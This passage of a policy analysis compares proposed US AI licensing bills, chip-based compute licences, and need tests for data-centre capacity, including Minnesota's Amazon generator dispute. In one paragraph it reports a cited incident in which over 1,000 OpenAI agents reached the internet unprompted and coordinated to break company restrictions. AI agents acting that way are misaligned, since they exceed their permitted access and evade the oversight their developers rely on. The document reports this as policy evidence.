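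ControlAI and the Sanders–Casar bill add outright prohibitions. ControlAI would ban systems that surpass humans in general tasks, systems that can escape their designated environments, and AI that improves or develops other AI. It would apply these bans even to models below the compute thresholds. The last ban, read literally, would forbid distillation and much other routine work in which one model helps train another.

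The Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence changed before the bill was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release announcing the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only matched people at most tasks would have fallen under the first version but not the second. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

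Roll Call reports a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Which systems the ban covered would depend largely on the department's rules. If one successful deception in a test counted, many ordinary models could be banned.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers would receive a report on their model's risks, but the model wouldn't have to meet any standard. A developer that had cooperated fully could release it even if the report was alarming. The bill therefore makes full cooperation a condition for deployment but doesn't give the Energy Department a licensing authority's power to refuse permission.

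**Politicised decisions.** The Blaze warns that officials would use this authority to favour politically connected companies or promote an ideology. Vague standards make that easier, and a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss is more exposed to pressure than the independent regulator ControlAI wants. The Sanders–Casar pause has a particular weakness because a president could shorten it by filling the department's posts quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

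The danger exists even without a licensing law, as the government's interventions in the Anthropic and OpenAI releases of 2026 showed. A statute with published criteria and written reasons might leave officials less discretion than they have now. The Blaze favours dispersing authority among the states, so that one captured or mistaken regulator couldn't affect the whole country. But a developer could then train in the most permissive state and serve customers everywhere.

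### Permission to release

Belfield would let the regulator hold back a high-risk model and require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. ControlAI's application licence covers products that others build on a licensed model, with automatic approval for some of them. The brief doesn't specify a separate licence for the developer's own release. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department would inspect powerful models, and each would need its approval before deployment.

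The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, and it expressly includes open-source release. Being strict about open-source release is sensible, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. However, the definition leaves out a company's own use of its model.

That omission matters given the incidents Sanders and Casar cite. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an episode that became known in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The senator's office also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or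 pause development if their safeguards fell short, and accuses them of racing ahead anyway. These events are a good argument for outside checks, but a licence that applies only at release would have come too late. The Hawley–Blumenthal duty to take part in testing begins earlier, when a developer takes steps to start a training run, so federal testers might have seen such a model sooner.

### Deadlines, appeals and renewal

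Neither ControlAI's brief nor Belfield's description of pre-approval gives a deadline for decisions, a licence term, or rules on appeals or transfers. Aguirre's remote permission would need regular renewal, but he doesn't propose an interval or explain what an operator could do about a refusal. The published summaries of the Sanders–Casar bill give no time limit for reviewing a charter or a model, or for the pause.

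The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets deadlines only for the department's planning, not for its testing. The ban on deploying without taking part in the programme has no delayed start, although the programme might not exist for the first 90 days. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the ban has no matching end date, so a developer could be required to join a programme that had closed.

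None of the schemes covers transfers or expansions in much detail. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a developer to include anyone who owns or substantially modifies an advanced system, so a buyer of a model would take on the developer's duties. No scheme specifies whether a training licence would remain valid if the developer doubled the size of the run halfway through.

General American law fills some of these gaps. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can ask a court to overturn an agency's final decision or to compel one that the agency has unreasonably delayed. Before revoking a licence, an agency must normally give written notice and a chance to comply. A licence for a continuing activity stays valid while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. But a court may tolerate a delay of many months, a very long time for a developer with tens of thousands of idle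 chips.

The First Amendment could require more. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law that didn't guarantee prompt decisions and prompt judicial review. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, but courts haven't settled whether training a model or publishing its weights would receive similar protection. A licence that depends on a model's ability to help build weapons is easier to defend than one that depends on the opinions in the model's answers. But if courts followed *Freedman*, a law without deadlines or judicial review would be vulnerable, so drafters have a practical reason to include both.

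Congress's authority to create a federal licence is less doubtful, because AI services cross state lines. Even The Blaze accepts that Congress has substantial power over interstate commerce. Orders to destroy a model or forfeit a company's property would raise separate due process questions.

### Revocation and penalties

ControlAI's regulator could withdraw licences, delete a company's AI systems and pursue offenders criminally. According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders–Casar department could have a system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and offending companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit related assets. Individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company, though their summary doesn't define it.

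The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, or at least $365 million over a year, and has no upper limit. New York's frontier AI law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million in total.

Aguirre would also make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and any company responsible could have to pay the full damages. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by, for example, getting an agency or accredited auditor to approve a safety case, so developers would have a reason to seek approval even where the law doesn't require a permit. But the threat of lawsuits works poorly for the worst cases, since no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

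### A moratorium until Congress passes a licensing law

The moratorium bill has no application procedure, because no data centre it covers could get permission. It counts any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale" as an AI data centre, but does not define "at scale". It also counts any site above 20 MW that uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The cooling and rack-power tests help to separate AI data centres from older ones, though some scientific computing facilities would also meet them. Buildings on connected sites count together if the same company controls them.

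The ban would stop new and half-finished projects, as well as upgrades to existing sites. The bill does not define an upgrade or exempt small ones. It sets no fine for violations, but the Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance.

Congress could end the moratorium only by passing one or more laws that expressly terminated it and met the bill's conditions. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and give affected communities the power to reject them. The bill uses the moratorium on construction to press for both a licensing system for models and a wide economic programme. If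 Congress agreed on model safety but not on union jobs or climate policy, the moratorium would stay in place.

### A licence that the chip checks

Enforcing an ordinary licence depends on inspectors noticing violations. Under Aguirre's plan, a remote "governor" would instead give the chips in a large cluster permission to compute. It would receive data on their activity and requests for more computing. This could be done with cryptography.

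The manufacturer would give each chip a unique identity, a counter and a copy of the regulator's public key, which can check the regulator's digital signatures but can't create them. When the chip's allowance ran low, it would send the regulator a fresh random number, which would prevent an operator from reusing an old licence. If the regulator agreed, it would sign a message containing the chip's identity, that number and a new allowance. The chip would verify the signature and continue. If its allowance ran out, it would stop or slow down.

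Suppose each licence allowed an H100 to perform 10²¹ operations. At 40% utilisation, the chip would use that up in about 29 days. Ten thousand chips with such licences could perform 10²⁵ operations in total, enough to reach several of the proposed thresholds within a month. The regulator couldn't tell from one chip's count whether the other 9,999 were working on the same job, so it would need to know how the cluster was wired and who was using it.

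Only some of the technology exists. An H100 can already use a built-in key to prove its identity and the state of its firmware to a remote computer. A dependable licence would also need a counter that the owner couldn't reset and protection against tampering by someone with months of physical access to the chip. Aguirre thinks software and firmware updates could meet many of his requirements on existing hardware, but that a robust version would need new generations of chips. Belfield likewise places hardware features late in his plan, after a chip registry and random audits. Millions of chips already in use would lack the strongest protections for years.

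Such a system would also create a single point of failure. If the regulator's servers went down, a hospital's AI service might stop along with a training run, unless the chips could keep running for a grace period. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, so the regulator would have to protect the key as carefully as the companies protect their model weights.

Belfield describes a milder technique that monitors chips without controlling them. An auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. This technique could suit an early version of a permit system better, because a mistake would lead to an inspection rather than a shutdown.

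### Developers moving abroad

A developer that is refused permission in the United States might train elsewhere. It would need an enormous cluster with power and chips, which takes years to build from scratch. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on following the rules. Countries without an internationally certified system of regulation could not import the chips. Existing export law sets no such condition for most allied countries. A licensing law would also have to cover American companies' training runs abroad, or a developer could avoid it by renting a foreign cluster.

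Competition from Chinese companies is harder to deal with, since an American licence wouldn't bind them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China could continue while the United States slows down. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill directs the government to seek such an agreement. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union, but those talks concerned weapons that both sides already had and could count. Aguirre is more explicit about what happens if diplomacy fails, saying the United States could lift its pause if other countries didn't take similar steps.

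The moratorium bill would ban exports of computer hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. The ban would begin on the day of enactment, before the United States itself had passed those laws. Few if any allies would qualify at first, so the bill could cut off most foreign buyers of American AI chips and shift their business to Chinese suppliers.

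### Prospects after the November elections

None of the three bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

Before the November election, the Los Angeles Times considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to succeed in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers, according to Landes, so they should control the committees that decide which bills advance, and the bill now has a better chance of a hearing. It still looks unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president, because he has repeatedly opposed this kind of control and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The moratorium bill has the same problem. At least 47 winning candidates supported a federal moratorium, but Congress has 535 voting members.

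Support is also uneven among people who worry about superintelligence. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

The Hawley–Blumenthal approach probably has a better chance of passing, since it began with a senator from each party and doesn't let officials refuse a model. A separate proposal from Republican Sen. Blackburn's office includes an Energy Department testing programme of the same name. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Mandatory testing could therefore arrive years before a licence, which may never come.

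## Testing whether new capacity is needed

The licensing proposals would have officials judge whether a training run or a model is safe enough, but they don't appear to require the developer to show that anyone needs the extra computing power. Many American states already require this of companies building power stations or hospitals. Under this rule, known as a need test, a regulator can refuse a safe and fully financed project because existing capacity is enough. So far the need test has applied to data centres mainly through their backup generators.

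### What the applicant has to prove

Some regulators approve new capacity only if it is needed. American law usually calls this approval a certificate of need or a certificate of public convenience and necessity. Requiring it makes most sense for monopolies. A utility recovers the cost of a power station from customers who can't buy elsewhere, so a regulator checks before construction that those customers will need the station.

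Minnesota's test is one of the more demanding. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *216B.243 Certificate of Need for Large Energy Facility* requires the applicant to show that energy conservation and load management (cutting or shifting customers' consumption) could not meet the demand more cheaply. If the plant uses a nonrenewable fuel, the applicant must also show that it has explored renewable sources and that its own choice costs less, counting environmental costs. The state's Public Utilities Commission examines the accuracy of the demand forecast and holds at least one public hearing. It must decide within 12 months, unless it extends the deadline for good cause, and can approve the plant, refuse it or require changes.

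The applicant doesn't carry the whole burden of proof. The commission's own rule, in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *7849.0120 Criteria* (2009), says it must grant the certificate if four conditions hold:

- Refusal would probably harm the adequacy, reliability or efficiency of the energy supply.
- Nobody has proved that a more reasonable and prudent alternative exists.
- The facility will benefit society in a way compatible with protecting the environment and human health.
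- Nothing in the record shows that the facility will break other agencies' rules.

The second and third conditions use the civil standard of proof, more likely than not. An opponent who prefers batteries to diesel therefore has to prove that batteries are the better choice. The statute separately requires the applicant to prove that renewable power would cost more.

### Why computing is different

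An electricity forecast covers a fixed territory. The utility must serve everyone in it, and a shortage causes blackouts. If the utility builds too much, its customers pay for the idle plant.

A cloud company has no such territory, and can often serve a customer in Minneapolis from Iowa or Ireland. If it buys too many chips, its investors lose the money, although other electricity customers may still have to pay for the grid upgrades built for those chips. Demand also depends heavily on the company's prices, and a firm that gives away a chatbot can find uses for almost any number of chips.

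A regulator could assess the need for new deployment capacity by looking at how busy the existing chips are. The need for training capacity is harder to assess because a training run has no customers while it is under way. The evidence that a developer needs a cluster of a certain size would be its own plan to train a model of a certain size, which it often makes because a rival is doing the same.

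Two factors in Minnesota's rule could nonetheless extend the commission's review to computing. One is whether the applicant's promotional practices created the demand, which would be difficult for a company with a free product to answer. The other is the "socially beneficial uses of the output". If a generator's whole output runs servers, the commission could arguably ask what the servers are used for. By November 2025 no data-centre company had filed an application that would test this.

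### Amazon's 250 generators in Minnesota

In late 2024 Amazon asked the Minnesota commission to confirm that the emergency generators at its planned data centre in Becker, beside a coal plant due to close, did not need a certificate. The American Public Power Association reports that Amazon wanted about 250 diesel generators, each with a capacity between 250 kW and 2.75 MW. Together they could supply the site's expected peak load of 600 MW, which is close to the output of the Monticello nuclear plant.

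The threshold for a certificate is 50 MW, about 18 times the capacity of the largest generator. But *216B.2421 Definition of Large Energy Facility* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) also covers any "combination of plants at a single site" whose combined capacity reaches that threshold. Together, the diesel generators came to 12 times the threshold.

Amazon relied on the next words in the definition, which mention the transmission lines needed to connect a plant to the grid. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Amazon wants to limit review of 250 diesel generators*, the company argued that only power sent to the grid counted. It said the generators' effective output was zero because its data centre would use everything they produced. Amazon expected to test them for fewer than 15 hours a year and otherwise run them only in power cuts, when the site would need electricity within 10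 seconds. It also cited a 1993 decision that had excused Xcel Energy, the local utility, from getting a certificate for a much smaller set of backup diesel generators at its Prairie Island nuclear plant.

Attorney General Keith Ellison's office and the state Commerce Department read the law as counting the full 600 MW. Ellison's office pointed out that federal regulators had required the generators at Prairie Island, whereas Amazon had chosen diesel for itself. It also argued that the choice affected the grid even without a connection, because air permits limit how long diesels can run, while a cleaner source could run more often and help the wider system when demand was high. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy added that no other permit would require Amazon to explain whether alternatives existed.

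Becker officials and three construction unions sided with Amazon. A union researcher compared the case to a utility interfering in what people do at home when their power fails. The comparison leaves out the scale, but Amazon's side had a reasonable point about the law's purpose. Need tests protect customers from paying for plants they don't need, and Xcel's customers would not have paid for these diesel generators. The state based its case on pollution and overlooked alternatives, which Minnesota's test also covers.

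On 28 February 2025 the commission voted 4–0 that Amazon needed a certificate. Tomich (2025) noted in *Amazon needs permit for Minnesota data center backup power* that the ruling opened the amount and type of backup power to debate. Commissioner John Tuma, a Republican, suggested that equipment connected to the grid might also benefit other users. At the same meeting the commission excused Amazon from supplying some of the data normally required in an application, so it was willing to simplify the process.

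Amazon and some commissioners disagreed about how much delay this would cause. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Amazon must prove it needs 250 diesel generators at Becker data center* (2025), Amazon had told Becker that the process could take two years and limit the size of the project. Some commissioners doubted that the process would add much delay, because it could run alongside the site permit that Amazon needed anyway. The statute partly supports them, since it calls for a joint hearing on site and need unless the commission finds good reason to separate them.

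### What the legislature and Amazon did next

House Republicans in the Minnesota Legislature had already advanced a bill to reverse the outcome. It would have exempted a data centre's backup generators from the need test even if their combined capacity was 50 MW or more. A Senate version kept part of the inquiry. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF1393 Fiscal Note* (2025) says permit applicants would have to discuss reasonable alternatives, including their costs and environmental effects. This is a much weaker requirement than proving that no alternative is cheaper. The bill went back to committee on 28 April, the last action that FastDemocracy's *Data center energy generation redundancy establishment* (2025) records.

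Amazon suspended the project in May. In June the legislature passed a broad data-centre law, which the governor approved on 14 June. *Act Summary Chapter 12* (Eleff and Williams, 2025) lists the law's provisions, including reviews of heavy water use, annual fees of $2 million to $5 million for large sites, and sales tax exemptions that last up to 35 years. The summary lists no exemption for backup generators.

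People involved gave different reasons for Amazon's withdrawal:

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Timelines for permits and utility agreements had become "more uncertain" |
| Rep. Shane Mekeland, sponsor of the House bill | The legislature's final deal on data centres |
| R Street Institute, a free-market think tank | The commission's ruling on the generators |
| Xcel Energy | Factors unrelated to its own readiness to supply the site |

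*Amazon suspends Minnesota data center* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) includes statements from Amazon and Xcel. Government Technology quotes Mekeland, and the R Street Institute gives its view in a review of the legislative session. The causes are hard to separate because legislative leaders had agreed to end the sales tax exemption on data centres' electricity about a week before the announcement. The ruling probably mattered, since Amazon cited permits and had lobbied to undo the ruling. But Amazon kept the 348 acres it had bought for $73.5 million, which suggests it wanted the option to return.

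The Minnesota Star Tribune's *As huge data centers spread across country, developers are halting projects* (2025) reports that the developer Oppidan also halted two Minnesota projects in November 2025, blaming the time needed to permit backup generators. Christina Brusven, a lawyer who had represented Amazon before the commission, would tell clients to expect a wait of 12 to 18 months, and perhaps two years for the first applicant. Nine months after the ruling, no developer had taken the test and the commission had still not decided whether a data centre needed its diesel generators, but the test had already affected investment.

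Another attempt at an exemption came in April 2026 with the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5100* (2026). As introduced, the bill would exempt data-centre backup generators from the need test and instead require an environmental assessment that discusses alternatives. Minnesota House of Representatives' *Certificate of need requirement for large energy facilities has a new exemption* describes an exemption that did become law, but it covers rebuilding smaller power lines.

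### Maryland and North Dakota

Maryland had a similar dispute earlier, but it ended with an exemption for backup generators. In October 2023 Aligned Data Centers pulled out of a planned 264 MW campus after the state's utility commission refused to exempt its 168 backup generators from state approval. Data Center Frontier's *Minnesota PUC Says No to Amazon's Bid to Fast-Track 250 Diesel Generators* reports that in May 2024 Governor Wes Moore signed the Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act, which redefined "generating station" to exclude data centres' backup generators, and that Aligned revived its plans in Frederick almost immediately.

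Maryland's legislators and governor were Democrats, whereas in Minnesota the push for an exemption came mainly from Republicans. A single large investor was apparently enough to persuade either party. Aligned left because of the certificate requirement and quickly returned once it was removed, which is better evidence than anything in Minnesota that the requirement itself can stop a project.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1579* would have applied something closer to a need test to data centres themselves. It would have required a certificate that "public convenience and necessity" called for the project. The applicant would have had to list everyone else providing a similar service in the area, and the commission would have notified those competitors of the hearing. But the bill defined a data centre as a facility that uses at least 20 MW and belongs to an investor-owned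 utility, so it would not have covered a site owned by Amazon or Microsoft.

*North Dakota House Bill HB1427* (2025) had a far wider definition, with no minimum size. It would have required a siting certificate and "a statement explaining the need" for the data centre. However, the bill's eleven considerations for judging an application did not include need, so officials would have had little guidance on how to use the statement. Both bills are described here as introduced in 2025 and should not be treated as North Dakota law.

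### Requests for power that nobody will use

Any need test based on forecasts has to account for proposed projects that will never be built. Data-centre developers have reason to file duplicate requests for grid connections, because a duplicate costs them little and a good site is worth a lot. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) collects testimony on how common duplicates are. A former Google director put connection requests at five to ten times the number of data centres being built. A manager at the grid operator PJM said companies were pitching the same data centres in different places. The consultants wrote the report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which had an interest in finding that forecasts were too high, but many of the people they quote work in the industry.

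Suppose a group of utilities has received requests for 5,000 MW. If developers file each project with 2.5 utilities on average, the requests represent 2,000 MW of distinct projects (5,000 ÷ 2.5). If developers then build 60% of that capacity, the real need is 1,200 MW, or 24% of the amount requested.

The answer is very sensitive to the two assumptions, and a regulator usually knows neither with much confidence.

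| Utilities per project | Share built | Real need |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80% | 2,667 MW |
| 2.5 | 60% | 1,200 MW |
| 4 | 40% | 500 MW |

The calculation also assumes that large projects are no more likely than small ones to be duplicates. The 1,200 MW figure is a forecast of what companies will build, which may be more than the public has reason to want.

A utility can't remove duplicate requests from its queue by itself, because the copies are in other utilities' queues, and the Texas disclosure rule covers only requests within the state. London Economics reports that utilities increasingly give early requests less weight in forecasts, but have very little history on which to base the weights. Utilities that own their power plants also have little incentive to be sceptical, since regulators generally allow them to earn a return on what they build.

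Contracts help more, because they can make a customer pay for a minimum share of its contracted power even if it doesn't use it. London Economics found minimums of 50% to 85%, which give customers a reason to ask for the right amount. But developers usually sign such contracts only after the utility has studied the request and quoted a cost, and by then the request may already be in the forecast.

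The consultants' most useful idea for AI is to check forecasts of data-centre demand against chip supply. They added up the regional forecasts, divided by the power each chip needs, and compared the result with what the world's factories could make. American plans for 2025 to 2030 would have needed 90% of the additional chips produced worldwide, although the country then accounted for less than half of demand. The percentage depends on uncertain assumptions about chip efficiency and factory growth. Still, a permit authority could ask to see an applicant's chip orders, which are harder to duplicate than requests for power.

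### Rationing capacity in Singapore and Ireland

A government can avoid forecasting need by fixing the amount of new capacity and choosing who gets it. Singapore, which has little land and almost no renewable energy of its own, paused new data centres in 2019. It began allowing them again in 2022 through a competition run by its Economic Development Board and Infocomm Media Development Authority.

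The pilot call offered about 60 MW. Applicants needed a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower. PUE is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computers, so cooling and other overheads could add no more than 30% to the computers' electricity use. The agencies also weighed each project's plans for cutting emissions and its value to Singapore's economy and position as a digital hub. In July 2023 they provisionally awarded about 80 MW, more than they had advertised, to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance.

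In 2024, Singapore planned at least 300 MW of further capacity. A second call, opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 MW, tightened the PUE limit to 1.25, and required at least half of the power to come from approved green sources.

These are small amounts for frontier AI. With Blackwell chips, 80 MW would run a single cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and Singapore split it four ways. The contest let officials compare projects by value instead of judging in the abstract whether each was needed. However, all the winners were established companies or backed by one, and "economic value" leaves officials plenty of discretion. Rationing also appears to have pushed construction across the strait to Johor, Malaysia, but land and power were also cheaper there, so the shift can't be attributed to the pause alone.

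Ireland's problem was grid capacity. By November 2021, data centres had contracts for about 1,800 MW and applicants wanted roughly 2,000 MW more, in a country whose peak demand was a little over 5,000 MW. That month, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities told grid companies to judge each application by whether the site was in a constrained area, whether the applicant could supply generation or storage equal to its demand, and whether it could cut consumption on request. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, in effect stopped offering new connections around Dublin and expected this to last until about 2028.

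Ireland's limits on new data centre connections were slow to work. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office, because sites with existing contracts kept increasing their use. A permit system that leaves old approvals in place would probably have the same lag.

In December 2025, a new Irish policy replaced the case-by-case approach with standing conditions. Large new data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match the demand they request. They have up to six years before they must also cover 80% of their yearly consumption with additional renewable power generated in Ireland. These conditions address the burden on the grid and don't require a company to show that its computing serves any need. They favour applicants with enough money to build generation or storage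 as well as a data centre.

### Evidence from American hospitals

Hospitals have by far the longest record of need tests. New York began in 1964, and a 1974 federal law pushed nearly every state to follow. Congress repealed that law in 1986, but about 35 states still require a certificate of need for some kinds of health facility or equipment. The theory was that insurers paid hospitals for whatever they did, so a hospital that built more beds would find ways to fill them and raise everyone's costs.

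Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan found in 1998 that long-established certificate-of-need programmes were associated with about 5% less spending per person on acute care, but no significant reduction in total health spending. The programmes were also associated with about 2% fewer hospital beds, higher costs per day and higher hospital profits. The study found no surge in spending after states repealed their certificate-of-need laws.

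David Salkever and Thomas Bice reported in 1976 that certificate-of-need laws had slowed the growth in beds without reducing hospitals' total investment. Regulators had controlled beds, which were the easiest thing to count, so hospitals had put the money into new services and equipment instead.

Findings on access are mostly unfavourable to certificate laws. Thomas Stratmann and Christopher Koopman found about 30% fewer rural hospitals per head in states with these laws. Both worked at the time for the Mercatus Center, which campaigns for lighter regulation. States with these laws also differ from the others in many ways, so the laws probably do not explain the whole gap. The evidence on quality is more mixed. A 2002 study of Medicare patients found that the odds of dying after heart bypass surgery were about 22% higher in states without such laws, possibly because operations were spread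 across more hospitals and each did fewer. A later study of bypass surgery found no such difference.

The clearest complaint is that in many states an existing hospital can object to a newcomer's application, which lets it delay a competitor and add to its legal costs. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department concluded in 2004 that the laws had failed to contain costs and could protect incumbents from competition. In 2020 Conover and James Bailey reviewed 90 studies and found no definitive answer on spending, health outcomes or access, although they roughly estimated that the laws' costs exceeded their benefits. The lack of a definitive answer seems fair, because few studies can separate the effects of the law from other differences between states.

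### Which findings carry over

An AI need test would pose almost the same risk to competition. If existing cloud companies were allowed to argue that they had spare capacity, they would have an incentive to do so every time. North Dakota's draft had this flaw because it provided for notices to competitors. An authority could reduce the risk by collecting usage data itself and giving rivals no formal role.

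Salkever and Bice's finding also seems relevant. If a law limited megawatts, developers would buy more efficient chips, and if it limited domestic chips, they would rent chips abroad. Total computing power could keep rising while the permitted quantity stayed fixed.

The hospital cost findings apply poorly to AI. Hospitals could pass the cost of overbuilding to insurers, but an AI company mostly bears that cost itself. The exception is grid equipment, which other electricity customers may end up paying for, but minimum bills address that problem more directly than a need test would. A patient needs a hospital nearby, while a user can get answers from a model running in another state, so one state's refusal to permit new capacity would deprive few people of access. National rationing could raise prices or lengthen waits for everyone, but the hospital studies compare states, so they can't be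 used to estimate how much.

Having fewer hospital beds counted as a failure for patients, but someone who wants slower growth in AI computing might count an equivalent reduction as a success, though 2% would hardly be enough. Hospital laws were never meant to prevent catastrophes, so their poor record on costs isn't evidence against licensing for safety.

### A need test for safety or public benefit

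No government or research group appears to have published a need test of this kind for frontier computing. Singapore comes closest to testing for public benefit, but it judges competing applications on national economic value and energy use, not on the safety of models.

Such a test for deployment would have to start with the capacity a company already has. For example, an operator might have 100,000 chips, with 55,000 busy on average, and ask to add 50,000. To leave room for busy hours, it plans to use 80% of its chips.

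| Expected growth in demand | Busy chips needed | Fleet needed at 80% use | New chips justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77,000 | 96,250 | None |
| 80% | 99,000 | 123,750 | 23,750 |
| 120% | 121,000 | 151,250 | 51,250 |

The operator would get none, about half or all of its request, depending on the growth forecast. It is best placed to make that forecast but also has a strong incentive to inflate it. An authority could compare companies' past forecasts with actual demand and discount new forecasts from those that had overstated their needs. It would also have to decide whether to count demand created by free services. Minnesota's rule on promotional practices suggests that such demand might not count.

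Public benefit is harder to measure than use. A busy chip may be helping to design a drug or producing spam, and the operator may not know which, particularly if it protects its customers' privacy. The authority could ask for a share of capacity to go to hospitals, universities or safety research, and check the contracts to confirm that it does. That would provide some public benefit, but it wouldn't show that the rest of the cluster was worth having.

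For safety, the useful thing to measure would be the extra risk from the new capacity. With more chips, a company can train a more capable model, or run more copies of an existing one than it can monitor. An examiner could ask whether the company's security and monitoring would grow in step with the cluster. This would assess whether the applicant can run the capacity safely, which a licensing authority can do without deciding whether the capacity is needed.

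One part of Minnesota's test, the search for a less harmful alternative, might transfer well. A developer could be required to show that a smaller or more specialised model would not serve its stated purpose. This would work for a company that wanted to predict the shapes of proteins, since examiners could compare models on that task. It would fail for a developer whose stated purpose was to build the most capable general model, because no smaller model could meet that aim. The authority would then have to decide whether the aim itself was acceptable, which is a decision for a legislature.

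## Transferring a permit to another owner, user or site

The owner, user or purpose of the chips may change after a regulator has reviewed a company's plans. Investors can buy the company that holds the permits, or the company can sell the site, lease the computers to another developer, or switch from training models to serving them. Most American approvals attach to land, equipment or a contract, so they usually continue after any of these four changes.

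### What happens to the existing approvals

| Event | Air permit | Zoning approval | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the permit holder | Stays with the company | Unaffected | Stays with the company, unless its contract requires consent to a new parent |
| Sale of the site | Passes to the buyer after paperwork | Passes with the land | Buyer usually needs the utility's consent |
| Lease of the computers | Stays with whoever runs the generators | Unaffected | Stays with the utility's customer |
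| Switch between training and deployment | Unaffected unless emissions rise | Unaffected | Unaffected unless the load changes |

When investors buy a company's shares, the company remains the same legal person and keeps its permits. Antitrust officials may review a large purchase, and a federal committee may examine a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but neither review reopens the site's approvals.

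When a site is sold, the buyer and seller send the air agency a written agreement giving the date on which responsibility for the federal operating permit passes to the buyer. If nothing else in the permit has to change, the agency can treat this as an administrative amendment and need not hold a public hearing. For a state construction permit, Texas requires only that the new owner notify the environmental agency within 30 days after the sale. Zoning regulates land use rather than ownership, and New York's highest court has rejected conditions that tied an approval to a named owner.

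An approval is more likely to end because of delay than because of a sale. A federal construction permit for a major source of air pollution generally lapses if construction hasn't started within 18 months. In Virginia, a land use that newer zoning forbids can lose its protection if it stops for two years.

None of these approvals transfers to another site. An owner who trucks servers from Tennessee to Ohio relies on the Ohio site's permits, but needs no federal permit to move the chips within the country. Export rules would apply if the owner sent them abroad.

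In Texas, switching the campus from training to serving customers could cause problems if the owner had accepted interruptible power for part of it. The switch would need nobody's consent, but power cuts would disrupt the new service more than they disrupt training.

### Selling a place in the grid queue

A grid connection is the approval that companies most want to buy, because getting a new one can take years. Under FERC's standard procedures for power plants, a developer may transfer its place in the queue only to a company that acquires the specific plant in the application, and the connection point must stay the same. After signing a connection agreement, each party generally needs the other's written consent to transfer it, except to a creditworthy affiliate or to a lender as security.

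No equivalent national rule covers data centres, so transfers depend on the utility's contract. The draft Texas agreement would let the grid operator, ERCOT, reassign unused capacity in some circumstances, instead of it going to the highest bidder.

In PJM's territory, the owner of a retired power plant generally keeps the right to send power into the grid for a year after the plant closes. The owner can keep the right longer by applying within that year to reuse it, and can also transfer it to another company. A new gas plant that takes over the right can avoid some of the wait and the cost of new lines.

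But the right to send power to the grid doesn't include the right to draw power from it. A data centre at a closed coal plant gets a useful substation but still needs the utility to study its load. Developers at Homer City in Pennsylvania, where a coal plant closed in 2023, plan about 4.5 GW of gas generation on the site, largely for data centres there. The grid operator reviews the electrical effects of the replacement plant in such a project, but not who will use the computers.

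### A frontier cluster leased to a rival

A lease lets another developer decide what the chips do without changing the permit holder, whereas a sale puts a new name on some of the permits. Leasing is common because few developers can pay for a large data centre in advance. Memphis Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relays a report from June 2026 that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for sites totalling over 1 GW. Anthropic planned to operate those sites itself, whereas at Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis, it rented computers that another developer had already installed.

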